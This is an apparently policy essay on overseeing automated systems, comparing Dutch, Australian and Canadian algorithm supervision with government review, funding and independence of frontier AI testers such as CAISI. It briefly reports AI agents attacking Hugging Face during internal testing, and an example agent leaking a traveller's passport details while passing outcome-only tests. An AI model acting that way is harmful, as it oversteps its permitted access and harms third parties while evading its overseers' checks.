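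A frontier developer's leaders are in much the same position as the cabinet committee, because they also decide from an account that their staff have written. Whether this has had the same effect is unknown, because no public inquiry has yet examined the emails behind a frontier release as the Royal Commission examined those behind Robodebt.

The comparison with Robodebt is also limited, because the lawyers in that case were answering a yes-or-no question. A test of a frontier model more often suggests that the model might help somebody make a weapon, and honest experts can disagree about how likely that is. An executive who releases the model anyway may have found the warning unconvincing rather than ignored it. To tell which happened, an investigator would need to know what result the company had said beforehand would make it stop the release.

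### Who can stop a frontier model?

A developer can stop, and some developers promised that they would. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a pledge to pause if the company's safeguards fell behind what its models could do. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that left out the pledge. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for improving safety and on regular reports about risk.

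Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If a careful company stopped while others went on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its influence over how the technology developed. This is a serious argument, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger if a rival releases a similar model two months later. Withdrawing a promise that a company no longer expects to keep is also more honest than quietly breaking it later.

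The old pledge was meant for times when stopping would set a company back. Under the new policy, the promise to pause applies mainly when Anthropic has a long lead and would lose little by pausing, and Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is big enough. Its rivals can reason the same way, so each company could go on because the others would, even if all of them would prefer to stop together. Companies can still hold models back without a pledge, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't count on it.

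Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and require the developer to reduce a serious risk. Under Article 93, it can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

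The Commission can intervene, but developers don't need its permission to release a model. The Commission has to discover a problem, gather evidence and defend its decision, possibly in court, and people may already be using the model by then. It also can't stop a developer from selling the model elsewhere. The threat still matters because few companies would willingly lose the European market.

In the United States, President Trump chose a voluntary approach in an executive order on 2 June 2026. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), security agencies develop secret tests of how well models can hack. If a model does well enough, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the developer shares the model with selected "trusted partners". The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard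 and decides which models meet it. The article criticises this arrangement because no outsider can catch a mistake.

The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance (government permission before release) or permits. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an official told reporters in August that the government had finished the testing framework on time. CBS News found in September that the government had still not published it. Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, since a detailed test could teach an attacker something. It is harder to see why the public can't know what the government does if a model fails.

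A state government might want to go further, but Congress may prevent it. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would block, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The bill defines development as everything a developer does before deployment, so it could void a state law requiring the state's approval before release.

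### Release when the government is late

On 10 November 2026, Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would make the reviews compulsory. According to the government technology news site MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to the most powerful models before first release and after any substantial modification, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

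The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release. But if the government didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model anyway.

Suppose a developer submits a model on 1 March. The NSA has until 31 March to review it, or until 30 April if it extends the review. If it finds a danger on 20 April, it can insist on changes, but if it doesn't find that danger until 10 May, the model may already be on sale.

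There are good reasons for a deadline. Without one, an agency that is short of staff or afraid of blame can block a model indefinitely by doing nothing, and the developer has no decision to challenge in court. Delay also hurts people who would have benefited from the model, such as hospital staff who need to find weaknesses in their own computers before criminals do. A delay of several months could give the lead to a foreign competitor, and the United States might have no say over the safety of that competitor's model. If a model can be released when the deadline passes without a decision, the government has a strong reason to hire enough reviewers, since it would be embarrassed if a dangerous model were released because nobody had time to review it.

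The risk is that models are released before their reviews are finished. If seven developers each submitted four models or major modifications a year, there would be 28 reviews. Two teams that each took 30 days per review could complete 24, so four releases would go ahead without a finished review. If every review took the full 60 days, the teams could complete 12, and 16 releases would go ahead without one. Extending a review therefore helps with a difficult model but makes a backlog worse.

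Developers might also gain from responding slowly. If the review period keeps running while the NSA waits for documents, late answers improve a company's chance of release without conditions. Delays don't require bad faith, because busy engineers may leave the government's questions until last.

American merger law offers a solution. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and usually wait 30 days. If officials ask for more documents, the wait lasts until 30 days after the companies supply them. The companies can go ahead if the government does nothing by then, but they gain nothing by delaying the documents.

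Drug regulation suggests another change. A company can normally start testing a new medicine on people 30 days after applying, unless the US Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the medicine until the agency approves it. Similarly, if the NSA missed its deadline, a developer could release the model to a small number of known customers, but it would need the NSA's approval before offering the model to everyone. Complaints from the developer would still put some pressure on the NSA to finish, and a missed deadline would do much less damage.

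Robodebt also assumed by default that a debt was real when the person did not reply, which harmed people who often had little ability to respond. Under the American bill, the government's silence would put the public at risk, and people can't hurry the NSA and wouldn't know that it was late. At the least, the government should announce that a model went out without a finished review, so that customers and other regulators know to be careful.

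### Should release require approval?

A law that required government approval would address Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge. A company loses little by stopping if its rivals have to meet the same standard. Voluntary promises can't guarantee this, because a company that keeps its promise loses customers to a rival that breaks its own. A national law wouldn't bind a developer in another country, but it could stop that developer from selling an unapproved model to citizens of the country that passed it.

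The argument is strongest for models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone can copy the weights and run the model on their own computers, so no government can recall it. For a model that runs only on the developer's computers, an order issued after release might be enough. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down or slow models it considers too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). Companies would also have to build the technical means to do so.

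Opponents of requiring government approval can argue that a model's danger is hard to measure. Officials have no equivalent of a clinical trial, so a refusal could reflect an official's temperament, or a wish to punish a company that has annoyed the president. A long review may also be harder for small developers to afford than for large ones. And the NSA has its own interest in hacking tools, which could affect its recommendations.

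Requiring approval before release also doesn't prevent harm that a model causes earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 while the company was still testing them, before any review under the American bill would have been due. To prevent such an attack, a government would need rules about how companies test and use models internally.

An approval can also do harm if the approver doesn't have the facts. The Ombudsman's 2017 report allowed Human Services to tell critics that an independent official had reviewed Robodebt and found it consistent with the law, although the scheme was unlawful. Government approval of a frontier model could similarly make customers less careful, even if the developer had left its worst test result out of its submission.

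Gottheimer argues that the government must do the reviewing because outside testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances. He may be right about hacking and weapons, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Requiring approval is also easiest to justify for those dangers, since a mistake could kill many people and nobody could undo it. The case for approval is much weaker for other harms, such as a model that flatters its users, because the developer can usually withdraw or correct the model once people notice.

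The power to refuse is of little use unless reviewers have a right to see the original evidence and there is a penalty for hiding it. For example, the cabinet committee that approved Robodebt had the power to stop the scheme. An NSA reviewer should be able to read the developer's raw test results and speak privately to the staff who ran the tests, including anyone who argued against release.

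## Can oversight bodies keep up?

An oversight body needs to know which systems exist, and it needs staff, money, access, and independence. A law that let an outside reviewer read a developer's raw test results would provide only access. The reviewer would also have to know which models to ask about, have enough skilled colleagues to read the results, and be free to publish conclusions that the company or the government disliked.

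An oversight body needs to know what to oversee and have the legal power to inspect it, and having one doesn't make up for lacking the other. The Dutch data protection authority can inspect government systems that handle personal data and publish what it finds, but it has no complete list of those systems. CAISI, the American test centre, needs to watch only a small number of companies, but it has no legal right to see their models.

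### Knowing which systems exist

The Dutch Algorithm Register, which opened around the start of 2023, has grown slowly. The hundredth organisation joined in March 2024 and the thousandth algorithm appeared in July 2025, according to Digital Government, the Dutch government's news site on digitalisation. A May 2026 copy of the register lists 1,424 algorithms. It gained about 33 entries a month up to the thousandth and about 42 a month afterwards.

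These numbers mean little without knowing how many algorithms should be in the register. When it reached 1,000 entries, Privacy-Web reported that more than half of Dutch municipalities and more than three-quarters of the independent administrative bodies had registered nothing. More organisations have joined since, so the gaps have probably shrunk.

In 2024, the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks central government, counted 433 AI systems that departments and agencies were using or had tried. Of these, 120 were in regular use and 167 were still experiments. Only 5%, or about 22 systems, were in the register, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Nobody had properly assessed the dangers of about half of the 433. The Court's count is two years old and covers only AI in central government, whereas the register also lists municipal systems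 and simple sets of rules, so comparing the two totals wouldn't show how complete the register is today.

Registration is mostly voluntary, which explains much of the gap. In a letter published on its official documents site, Officiële bekendmakingen, the government once told parliament that it would make registration compulsory. In February 2026 registration was still barely compulsory, according to *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), a twice-yearly report by the data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

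Agencies also have some freedom in how they classify their systems. Ewout Irrgang of the Court of Audit saw "a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because risky systems must meet stricter EU rules. The data protection authority has noticed that organisations often label AI systems as ordinary algorithms, according to MLex's *Speed up AI Act implementation, Dutch data watchdog urges government* (2026). Some of this is probably confusion, since the boundary is hard to draw. But as with the Canadian questionnaire, the agency that would have to do the extra work also chooses the label.

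Existing entries can lack detail. The impact assessment field is blank in seven of the first ten entries in the May 2026 copy. One of the seven is for a system that matches job applicants to vacancies, which its owner has labelled high-risk and already uses. Ten entries are too few to represent the register, and a reader can't tell whether a blank means that nobody did an assessment or that somebody forgot to fill in the field.

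The government asked its internal audit service to examine the Algorithm Framework, a guide to the rules agencies must follow, and the quality and completeness of the register. The results came out in October 2026. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that the framework is often unknown and too complex, that register entries are incomplete, and that algorithms bought from suppliers are a blind spot. A town that buys a software package for its benefits office may not know that the package ranks applicants, so it can't register the ranking.

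Canada published its first federal AI register in November 2025. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed all 409 systems in the register. They counted the systems by user, developer and status, then coded each description for what it revealed about the data, staff and rules around the system. Only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations appear in the register. Some of the others may have no AI to report, but the register doesn't show which.

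Public servants use 86% of the systems internally, for jobs such as summarising documents or searching legal databases. About a fifth use personal information, and nearly a quarter of the entries don't list the data used. A border agency tool that flags travellers and goods that might be high-risk draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register.

Das and colleagues were more concerned about what the descriptions leave out. Many describe sorting or summarising, which software often gets wrong, without mentioning errors. An entry for software that checks identity documents says it works "when certain criteria are met" but doesn't list them. The entries also rarely explain how staff learn to spot a wrong result or what they should do about it. They make the systems look like reliable tools, although some shape decisions that a person might want to contest.

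The study covers what departments wrote, so it can't show that their staff lack training or that the software performs badly. A register also has to be short for people to read it. Still, a department could add a line giving the known error rate and another naming the person who checks the output. Both would help a supervisor choose which of the 409 systems to inspect.

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) identified 23 agencies that the law allows to make decisions by computer, under 64 statutes. In October 2025, staff searched each agency's website for automated decisions, as an ordinary person might. The OAIC published the method and results in January 2026 in *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*.

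Four of the 23 agencies disclosed that they used automated decisions, nine mentioned the subject without confirming any use, and ten didn't mention it. None had published a policy on the subject. The staff found outside evidence, such as news reports, that two of the agencies that had disclosed nothing were probably using automated decisions.

Some of the agencies that disclosed nothing may have had nothing to disclose, because an agency that is allowed to automate decisions doesn't necessarily do so. The commissioner's staff didn't ask them. That was reasonable for a test of what the public can find out, but it meant the commissioner didn't learn how many of the 23 automate decisions. Publication matters because the law bars an agency from disadvantaging someone through an unpublished rule if the person could lawfully have avoided the harm by knowing about it. The commissioner has since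 rewritten the publication guidelines to include the report's recommendations, according to OAIC's *icon alert edition 30*.

Most of the causes of these gaps do not apply to frontier AI. Hundreds of public bodies run thousands of obscure systems, but only a handful of developers release frontier models. Those developers publicize their launches heavily, so the models on sale are easy to list.

Oversight bodies can miss models that aren't on sale. A developer may use a new model internally for months, or test several versions that never reach customers, without telling any government. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company had to disclose the attack without knowing whose agents they were. A register of internal models would have given investigators a short list of companies to call, though it wouldn't have been enough to identify the one responsible. It would also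 be cheap to run because there are so few companies to ask.

### Staff and money

The Dutch cabinet set aside €1 million a year for the data protection authority to start supervising algorithms, and planned to raise this to €3.6 million in 2026. Amnesty International thought the funding was too little, according to DutchNews.nl's *‘Dangerous’ algorithms to be monitored by data protection watchdog*. Aleid Wolfsen, who heads the authority, warned businesses that it "can see everything", but with €1 million a year it can examine very little.

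The team mainly coordinates. It tracks risks across sectors, publishes its report twice a year, gives guidance and works with other supervisors. Citizens can report a harmful algorithm, and the authority decides whether to investigate. According to Digital Government, the government's internal auditors and the Court of Audit also examine algorithms in central government, so the team doesn't have to do everything itself.

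Although €3.6 million in funding was planned, the Dutch authority was still calling on the new cabinet in its February 2026 report to invest in supervisors' capacity and in the register and framework. The authority also graded how well the Netherlands controls AI. Registration and the visibility of incidents stayed at the lowest grade, "progress insufficient", and the legal framework and powers for supervision fell to that grade from "needs attention" six months earlier. The authority blamed much of the delay in carrying out the EU's AI Act on slow decisions about who should supervise and who should pay for it.

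A supervisor asking for a bigger budget has an interest in giving low grades, but the authority raised one grade, for the growth of the Dutch AI industry, and rated public trust as on course.

CAISI's budget is larger than the Dutch team's but small for its job. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI) budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's budget at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The budget ratios differ because Transformer includes a government loan that brings CAISI's funding to about $15 million this year. Both ratios imply that UK AISI has between $80 million and $90 million.

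Congress has kept CAISI's funding at $10 million for three years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would raise it to $20 million, the most that House rules allow such a bill to grant, according to Transformer. Obernolte thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody could yet say exactly how much CAISI would need.

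Dividing these sums by the number of systems to cover gives the amount available for each. For frontier AI, we use the earlier assumption that seven developers each submit four models or major changes a year, for a total of 28. For the Netherlands, we use the 1,424 registered algorithms.

| | Yearly budget | Systems to cover | Budget per system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch algorithm supervision (2026 plan) | €3.6 million | 1,424 | about €2,500 |
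| CAISSI (without the loan) | $10 million | 28 | about $360,000 |
| UK AISI | about $80 million | 28 | about $2.9 million |

The Dutch team can't examine every algorithm for €2,500 each, particularly as it also covers private companies. It has to choose which ones to examine, and an incomplete register makes it harder to choose well.

CAISSI's $360,000 per release seems large by comparison. If a specialist costs $300,000 a year, including computing, CAISSI could employ about 33 people, or 14 months of one person's work per release. But CAISSI also tests foreign models, advises on standards and does research. If those jobs take half its staff, each release gets seven months of one person's work.

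Seven skilled people could run existing tests on a model in a month, but they would struggle to build new tests at the same time. If each specialist costs $300,000 a year, timing people on the 50 long tasks described earlier would cost about $1 million. That is a tenth of CAISSI's budget, and it would cover only one set of tasks in one field.

Oversight bodies also can't easily hire the right people, even with more money. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told Congress that it is hard to recruit people into government, especially those who can test AI models, because companies pay them much more. He suggested bringing them in for limited "tours of duty". This could work, but they would then return to the industry they had been testing, perhaps to a company whose model they had just reviewed.

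The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, reported having more than 125 staff in 2025. Many of them do other work, such as funding research and helping European companies adopt AI, so the number who can test a frontier model is much smaller.

Oversight bodies for both welfare algorithms and frontier AI are short of staff, partly because of how much governments choose to spend on them. Competition for specialists is worse in frontier AI, but there are so few developers that a government could fix the shortage with a tiny share of its national budget. Even Obernolte's $100 million would be only about $3.6 million per release.

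### Access to the systems

An inspection of the Dutch tax service shows what an inspector can find from inside. In November 2026 the data protection authority reported that the service had failed ten of twelve checks, according to Metro's *Belastingdienst voldoet niet aan privacyregels, oordeelt waakhond* (2026). The service couldn't always tell who had looked at which records, and some systems let too many staff see personal data. It also did too little to prevent discrimination in the automatic criteria it used to select people.

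Dutch law requires a person to be involved in decisions of this kind, and the service couldn't show that this involvement was meaningful. A register entry might truthfully say that a staff member makes the final decision, but an inspector can ask for evidence that the involvement is meaningful, such as how often staff disagreed with the software and how long they spent on each case.

The inspection also found a problem few people would have thought to look for. The service put citizens' personal identification numbers into payment reference numbers, so anyone who knew a person's number could work out whether that person owed tax. The service plans to stop doing this at the end of the year.

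CAISI has no comparable right to inspect. It tests unreleased models from several large developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, under voluntary agreements, so a developer that disliked the results could stop cooperating. Developers can also limit private evaluators' access and end their work, according to the Associated Press.

Older safety agencies mostly avoid this problem. The US road safety agency can buy cars, so it crash-tests them and publishes the measurements without needing the manufacturer's permission. An AI test centre can subscribe to a chatbot, but only after release, and then it gets the version with safeguards switched on.

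The depth of access matters too. Sayash Kapoor, who studies AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that testers used to look only at an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight. An agent that booked the right flight but sent the traveller's passport details to the wrong website would pass such a test, and only someone who read every step would find the mistake.

More access therefore increases the need for staff. The agents in the Hugging Face attack exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 580 hours, or more than fourteen working weeks, to read them all once. Software can sort them first, but someone has to check the sorting. A company could give a reviewer everything they asked for and still be confident that nobody would finish reading it in 30 days.

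The European Commission, which does have a legal right to developers' documents, will have to hire enough people to read them.

An inspector has a stronger right to examine a Dutch tax system than an American tester has to examine an AI model that might help someone build a weapon. The tax service answers to an authority with legal powers because it handles personal data.

### Independence

EU law requires national data protection authorities to work independently of the governments that fund them. The Dutch authority has used this freedom to fine the tax service several times and to tell the cabinet publicly that its progress on registration was insufficient. But the cabinet still sets the authority's budget, which gives it a less visible way to influence the authority.

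The Australian commissioner is also independent, but was more careful. The report on automated decisions doesn't name the 23 agencies because it was meant to give guidance, not to criticise any one of them. An agency may be more willing to improve if nobody has embarrassed it, but a person reading the report can't tell whether the office handling her claim is one of the agencies that stayed silent.

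CAISSI is an office of the Commerce Department, and its staff work for officials who can replace its head at any time. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where Burns had worked. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute is now also its acting director, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

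In June the administration stopped CAISSI from publishing its model assessments, Transformer reported. By August, Congress was asking why. On 12 October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported, citing The Information, a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to Kratsios and the national cyber director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where decisions were made. In November two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI staff to report to it informally. The White House didn't answer specific questions about the centre.

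Some people see an advantage in the move, because a small office that reports to the president's advisers may get more attention and money. UK AISI's example suggests that closeness to the head of government can help. It too is part of a government department and has no legal powers over developers, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. Transformer judges that UK AISI has more influence across its own government than CAISSI does, for instance through its work with the national cyber security agency.

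Testers' closeness to the government is less of a worry if outsiders can see the test results. A minister may overrule the testers for good reasons, but has to explain why if their report is public. If the report is secret, the public can't tell whether the testers were overruled, ignored or never asked.

In the summer of 2026, the Commerce Department temporarily restricted exports of two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested one of them a few days earlier, and Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. According to Transformer, though, the decision came out of a contest for influence among the president's advisers and business leaders, and the tests had little effect on it. Financial Express, citing UPI, reports that the restrictions followed a dispute over the company's models and the Pentagon.

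If the models were dangerous, other developers needed to know what CAISSI had found, since their own models might do the same thing. But if the restrictions were about a quarrel with the Pentagon, customers needed to know the models were no more dangerous than before. A published assessment could have settled much of this, even with the most sensitive details removed.

Independence from the industry is also hard to secure. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. It may sincerely want a competent tester, and it would also benefit from a government body whose approval reassures customers. The request is good either way, but a tester that relies on companies for access, and on their lobbying for its budget, has reason to avoid upsetting them.

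### Would more staff be enough?

There is a good argument for governments to start by hiring more people, even if they do nothing else. UK AISI has no more legal power over developers than CAISI has. Yet OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models list several weaknesses that the British testers found and none that the Americans found, according to Transformer. Companies have a reason to let skilled testers in because their work is useful, so more funding can secure some access without a change in the law.

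The argument works best for developers that already want to be tested. A careful company invites skilled testers because it would rather learn about a weakness from them than from a criminal. A company in a hurry can give testers only a few days or turn them away, and they can't prevent this, however many there are.

In the Netherlands, more staff would let the data protection authority inspect more systems. It could also send people to look for unregistered algorithms, but a compulsory register would provide the same information for less money. If the 5% registration rate found by the Court of Audit had been typical of every agency, inspectors working from the register would have missed 19 systems out of 20.

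The tax service had been fined several times and monitored for years by a supervisor with full legal access, and it still failed ten points out of twelve. A spokesman said it would take some more years to put data protection in order everywhere. Old computer systems are slow to fix, so the delay isn't necessarily defiance. But a hundred more inspectors would mostly have found more faults, unless the service also spent more on repairs.

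CAISSI is the clearest case. Transformer describes its staff as some of the strongest technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's research on keeping models under human control. They seem to have tested one of the restricted models before the decision, but nobody in the federal government or at the companies had a legal duty to listen to them. Even if CAISSI had had eight times the money, the same advisers could still have made the same decision without its staff.

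The remedies also depend on each other. A tester with legal access to companies' documents needs enough staff to read them, and it needs the freedom to publish if anyone besides officials is to see its findings. A legal duty on companies is the slowest remedy to arrange because it takes an act of Congress. A sensible government would probably fund the staff first, because hiring is slow, and write the duties while the new staff settle in.

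Obernolte's bill would write CAISSI and its tasks into law, which would make it harder for an administration to abolish and might help it attract staff who want job security. Doubling its budget to $20 million would provide about $710,000 for each of the 28 releases. The bill also orders a study of whether CAISSI should have more powers and whether it should leave its parent institute, which is part of a department that mainly works to help American business grow. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to the Department of Energy, which already has classified research laboratories and staff with security clearances. In the meantime, a developer could still decline to let CAISSI test a release.

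## Does reform always wait for a scandal, and does it last?

In the months after a disaster, a legislature may give an overseer powers that it would refuse in an ordinary year. The Netherlands and Australia both promised to watch government algorithms more closely after software had helped push people into debt. Their cases also show that reform can come slowly even after a scandal, and that a government can leave much of it undone. Reform doesn't always wait for a scandal, though. Canada wrote its rules before it had a comparable one.

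### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs. The tax service pays it in advance and checks the claim later. For years, until 2019, the service treated tens of thousands of parents as suspected fraudsters, often because of a missing signature or a small payment they couldn't prove. It then demanded the whole benefit back, not just the part in doubt. A family that had received €15,000 a year for three years and couldn't prove it had paid €300 of its own share might owe €45,000.

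The tax service's software scored claims for risk and gave higher scores to parents without Dutch nationality. The data protection authority later called the service's approach "unlawful, discriminatory and contrary to privacy legislation", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*. The harm also came from the service's demands for full repayment, which relied on a strict reading of the law that the highest administrative court upheld until 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned in January 2021.

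Closer supervision of algorithms took longer. The national register opened around the start of 2023, about two years after the resignation, and the data protection authority began coordinating supervision that year. Amsterdam published a register of its own algorithms earlier, in September 2020. But journalists had been reporting on the benefits cases since 2018, so Amsterdam isn't a clear example of reform without a scandal.

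In 2024 the data protection authority judged that "very little has changed" since the parliamentary inquiry, and gave examples from across the government. The agency that pays student grants had looked for fraud with an algorithm that the authority called discriminatory and unsubstantiated. The unemployment benefits agency had used algorithms illegally for the same purpose. Aleid Wolfsen, the authority's head, thought these cases were probably "just the tip of the iceberg".

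This was an early verdict on the new arrangements, because it came in the authority's annual report for 2023, the year its new role began. Wolfsen was also arguing for a larger budget, and he welcomed a parliamentary recommendation to give the authority more money, which he said would let it answer every complaint. But his verdict is fair for the two years before the register opened, when the scandal was recent and agencies could have checked their own fraud software without waiting for a supervisor.

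The authority also noticed that, after a scandal over poor supervision, government bodies were increasingly hiring private firms to investigate their own privacy violations. For some agencies, this was in effect another way to supervise themselves. The authority conceded that they sometimes did so because its own capacity was limited, and that some of these investigations helped. However, the investigations also duplicated work, caused confusion about which standard applied, and gave private firms access to sensitive personal data.

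More recent evidence is not much better. The tax service, which had caused the scandal, failed most of the authority's checks in November 2026, almost six years after the government resigned. The resignation also did not end Mark Rutte's time as prime minister. His party won the election two months later, and he led the next government.

### What Australia accepted, and what it did

Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, led the Royal Commission into Robodebt, the scheme that calculated false debts by averaging people's yearly income. She reported on 7 July 2023, more than eight and a half years after an official first warned in writing that the method was unlawful.

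Two of her 56 recommendations were about automated decisions in general. The first asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in its services. Wherever departments used automated decisions, she said, people should have a clear way to seek review, departments' websites should explain the process in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. The second asked the government to consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit these systems, including for bias.

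The government accepted both recommendations in November 2023. Holmes had recommended only that it consider a new law and an audit body, so it could accept in full without promising to create either. In the overview of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government stated that it had "committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework", but in the detailed replies it promised only to "consider" both changes.

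This ambiguity explains why later accounts seem to contradict each other. In September 2026, The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to transparency or safeguards for automated decisions. Yet iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use* reported that the Attorney-General's Department was already developing a framework in January. On 20 July the government announced the work again as one of five AI safety priorities and put the Attorney-General in charge. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* gives the framework's aim as "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making".

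The July announcement was a political decision, not a draft law, as *Австралия начала регулировать «цифровых чиновников»* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, points out. The government had not decided which systems the rules would cover, whether they would bind contractors, what explanations people would get, how appeals would work or who would enforce the rules. So the government has committed more than once to developing a framework, but not to any particular safeguard or date. The Medical Republic is right that people affected by these decisions can't yet rely on any new protection, but wrong if it means that the government promised nothing.

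Departments can publish their algorithms, as Holmes recommended, without a new law. The health department published information about its aged-care algorithm on 6 October 2026, almost three years after the government accepted the recommendation and 20 days before the Commonwealth Ombudsman's critical report. According to EconoTimes, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, found that the department had not complied with either recommendation. This seems a little harsh on the second recommendation, because the department can't set up an audit body for the whole government.

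Anderson was more critical of the department's grasp of the law. He wrote that officials had not understood important parts of the rules they had drawn up themselves, and that they possibly still didn't, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Holmes had similarly found that officials built Robodebt without settling whether it was lawful.

Other reforms went faster. Officials could leave legal advice in draft if they disliked it, so Holmes recommended that departments finish each piece of advice within three months or record why they hadn't. The Department of Social Services had already issued guidance on this in November 2022, while the Royal Commission was still hearing evidence. The two departments behind Robodebt also began adding a duty to share legal advice to their agreement, so that one could no longer plan a scheme without learning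 that the other's lawyers thought it unlawful.

The Australian government had carried out 28 of the royal commission's 56 recommendations by October 2024, according to its *Update on Robodebt royal commission reforms*. A new tribunal for appeals against government decisions opened that month, and its members must report faults that affect many people. The government had also just introduced a bill for stricter scrutiny of agencies. In its 2023 response to the commission, it had promised new legal duties for officials who answer the Ombudsman's questions, which was sensible because officials had misled him in 2017.

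Departments could make most of the quick reforms themselves, through guidance, training or an agreement with each other. Reforms that would have let outsiders see more were slower, and the government rejected one outright. Holmes closed her report with an observation on the law that keeps cabinet documents confidential, and the government replied that it would not repeal that law. (iTnews counts 57 recommendations, probably because it includes this observation.) The government argued that ministers need to speak frankly in private, but the same confidentiality protected the 2015 proposal that did not mention averaging.

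Meanwhile, automation continued to spread. The aged-care algorithm became binding just under two years after the government accepted Holmes's recommendations. A 2026 bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which call for discretion or judgement. Ed Santow, a former human rights commissioner, said automated decisions about disability support would be harder to review. If the bill becomes law first, the general framework will have to fit around systems agencies already run.

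Some members of parliament have tried to move faster. The Senate passed a bill requiring the aged-care tool to support assessors' judgement and not replace it, but the lower house had not passed it by July 2026. On 7 September Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill to carry out Holmes's two recommendations. According to the machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks and explain automated decisions, and generally could not automate discretionary ones. The bill's own text may differ in detail. Bills from independent MPs rarely become law without the government's support. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November a Senate committee also called for a law letting assessors overrule the aged-care algorithm.

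The quick reforms have not prevented every repeat of the problem. In August 2025 the Ombudsman found that the government had wrongly cancelled more than 1,000 jobseekers' payments. Brookes reports in *Compliance tech automated unlawful payment cancellations* that the law had changed but the agencies' processes and computer systems had not kept up. One of the two agencies was Services Australia, the successor to the department that ran Robodebt. Ten months earlier, it had been finishing work on all 26 recommendations addressed to it. Some of the cancellations may date from before those reforms, so this doesn't prove that the reforms failed. It does show that a reform aimed at a past mistake, such as ignoring legal advice, may not prevent a new one, such as forgetting to update the software.

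Holmes doubted that recommendations would be enough to prevent another Robodebt, writing that this "will depend on the will of the government of the day".

### Canada's scheduled reviews

Canada is the clearest public-sector example of a government acting first. It launched its directive on automated decisions in 2019, without a Canadian scandal over such a system. Phoenix, a payroll system, had been paying thousands of Canadian public servants the wrong amounts since 2016, and Robodebt had been in the news abroad. Both may have made officials more careful, but Phoenix calculated wages and did not judge anyone's claim, so the directive was not a fix for that failure.

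The directive also has a built-in process for revising it. The Treasury Board Secretariat originally planned to review it every six months, which would have meant eight reviews in the first four years, but it completed three. The third review lengthened the interval to two years. Amendments followed in April 2023 and again 26 months later, in June 2025, after the fourth review.

The 2023 amendments dealt with several weaknesses that outsiders and officials had found. They replaced wording that had led some departments to think software was exempt if it played only a small part in a decision. They extended the rules to decisions about the government's own employees, and required departments to publish assessments and peer reviews before launch. The questionnaire now includes a question about why a department wants to automate a decision at all. For the fourth review, officials proposed stricter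 peer review and earlier reporting to the Secretariat.

These changes did not require anyone to lose a home first, and the Secretariat could correct an early mistake without admitting to a scandal. Scheduled reviews make it less risky to write rules early, because a bad rule need only last until the next review.

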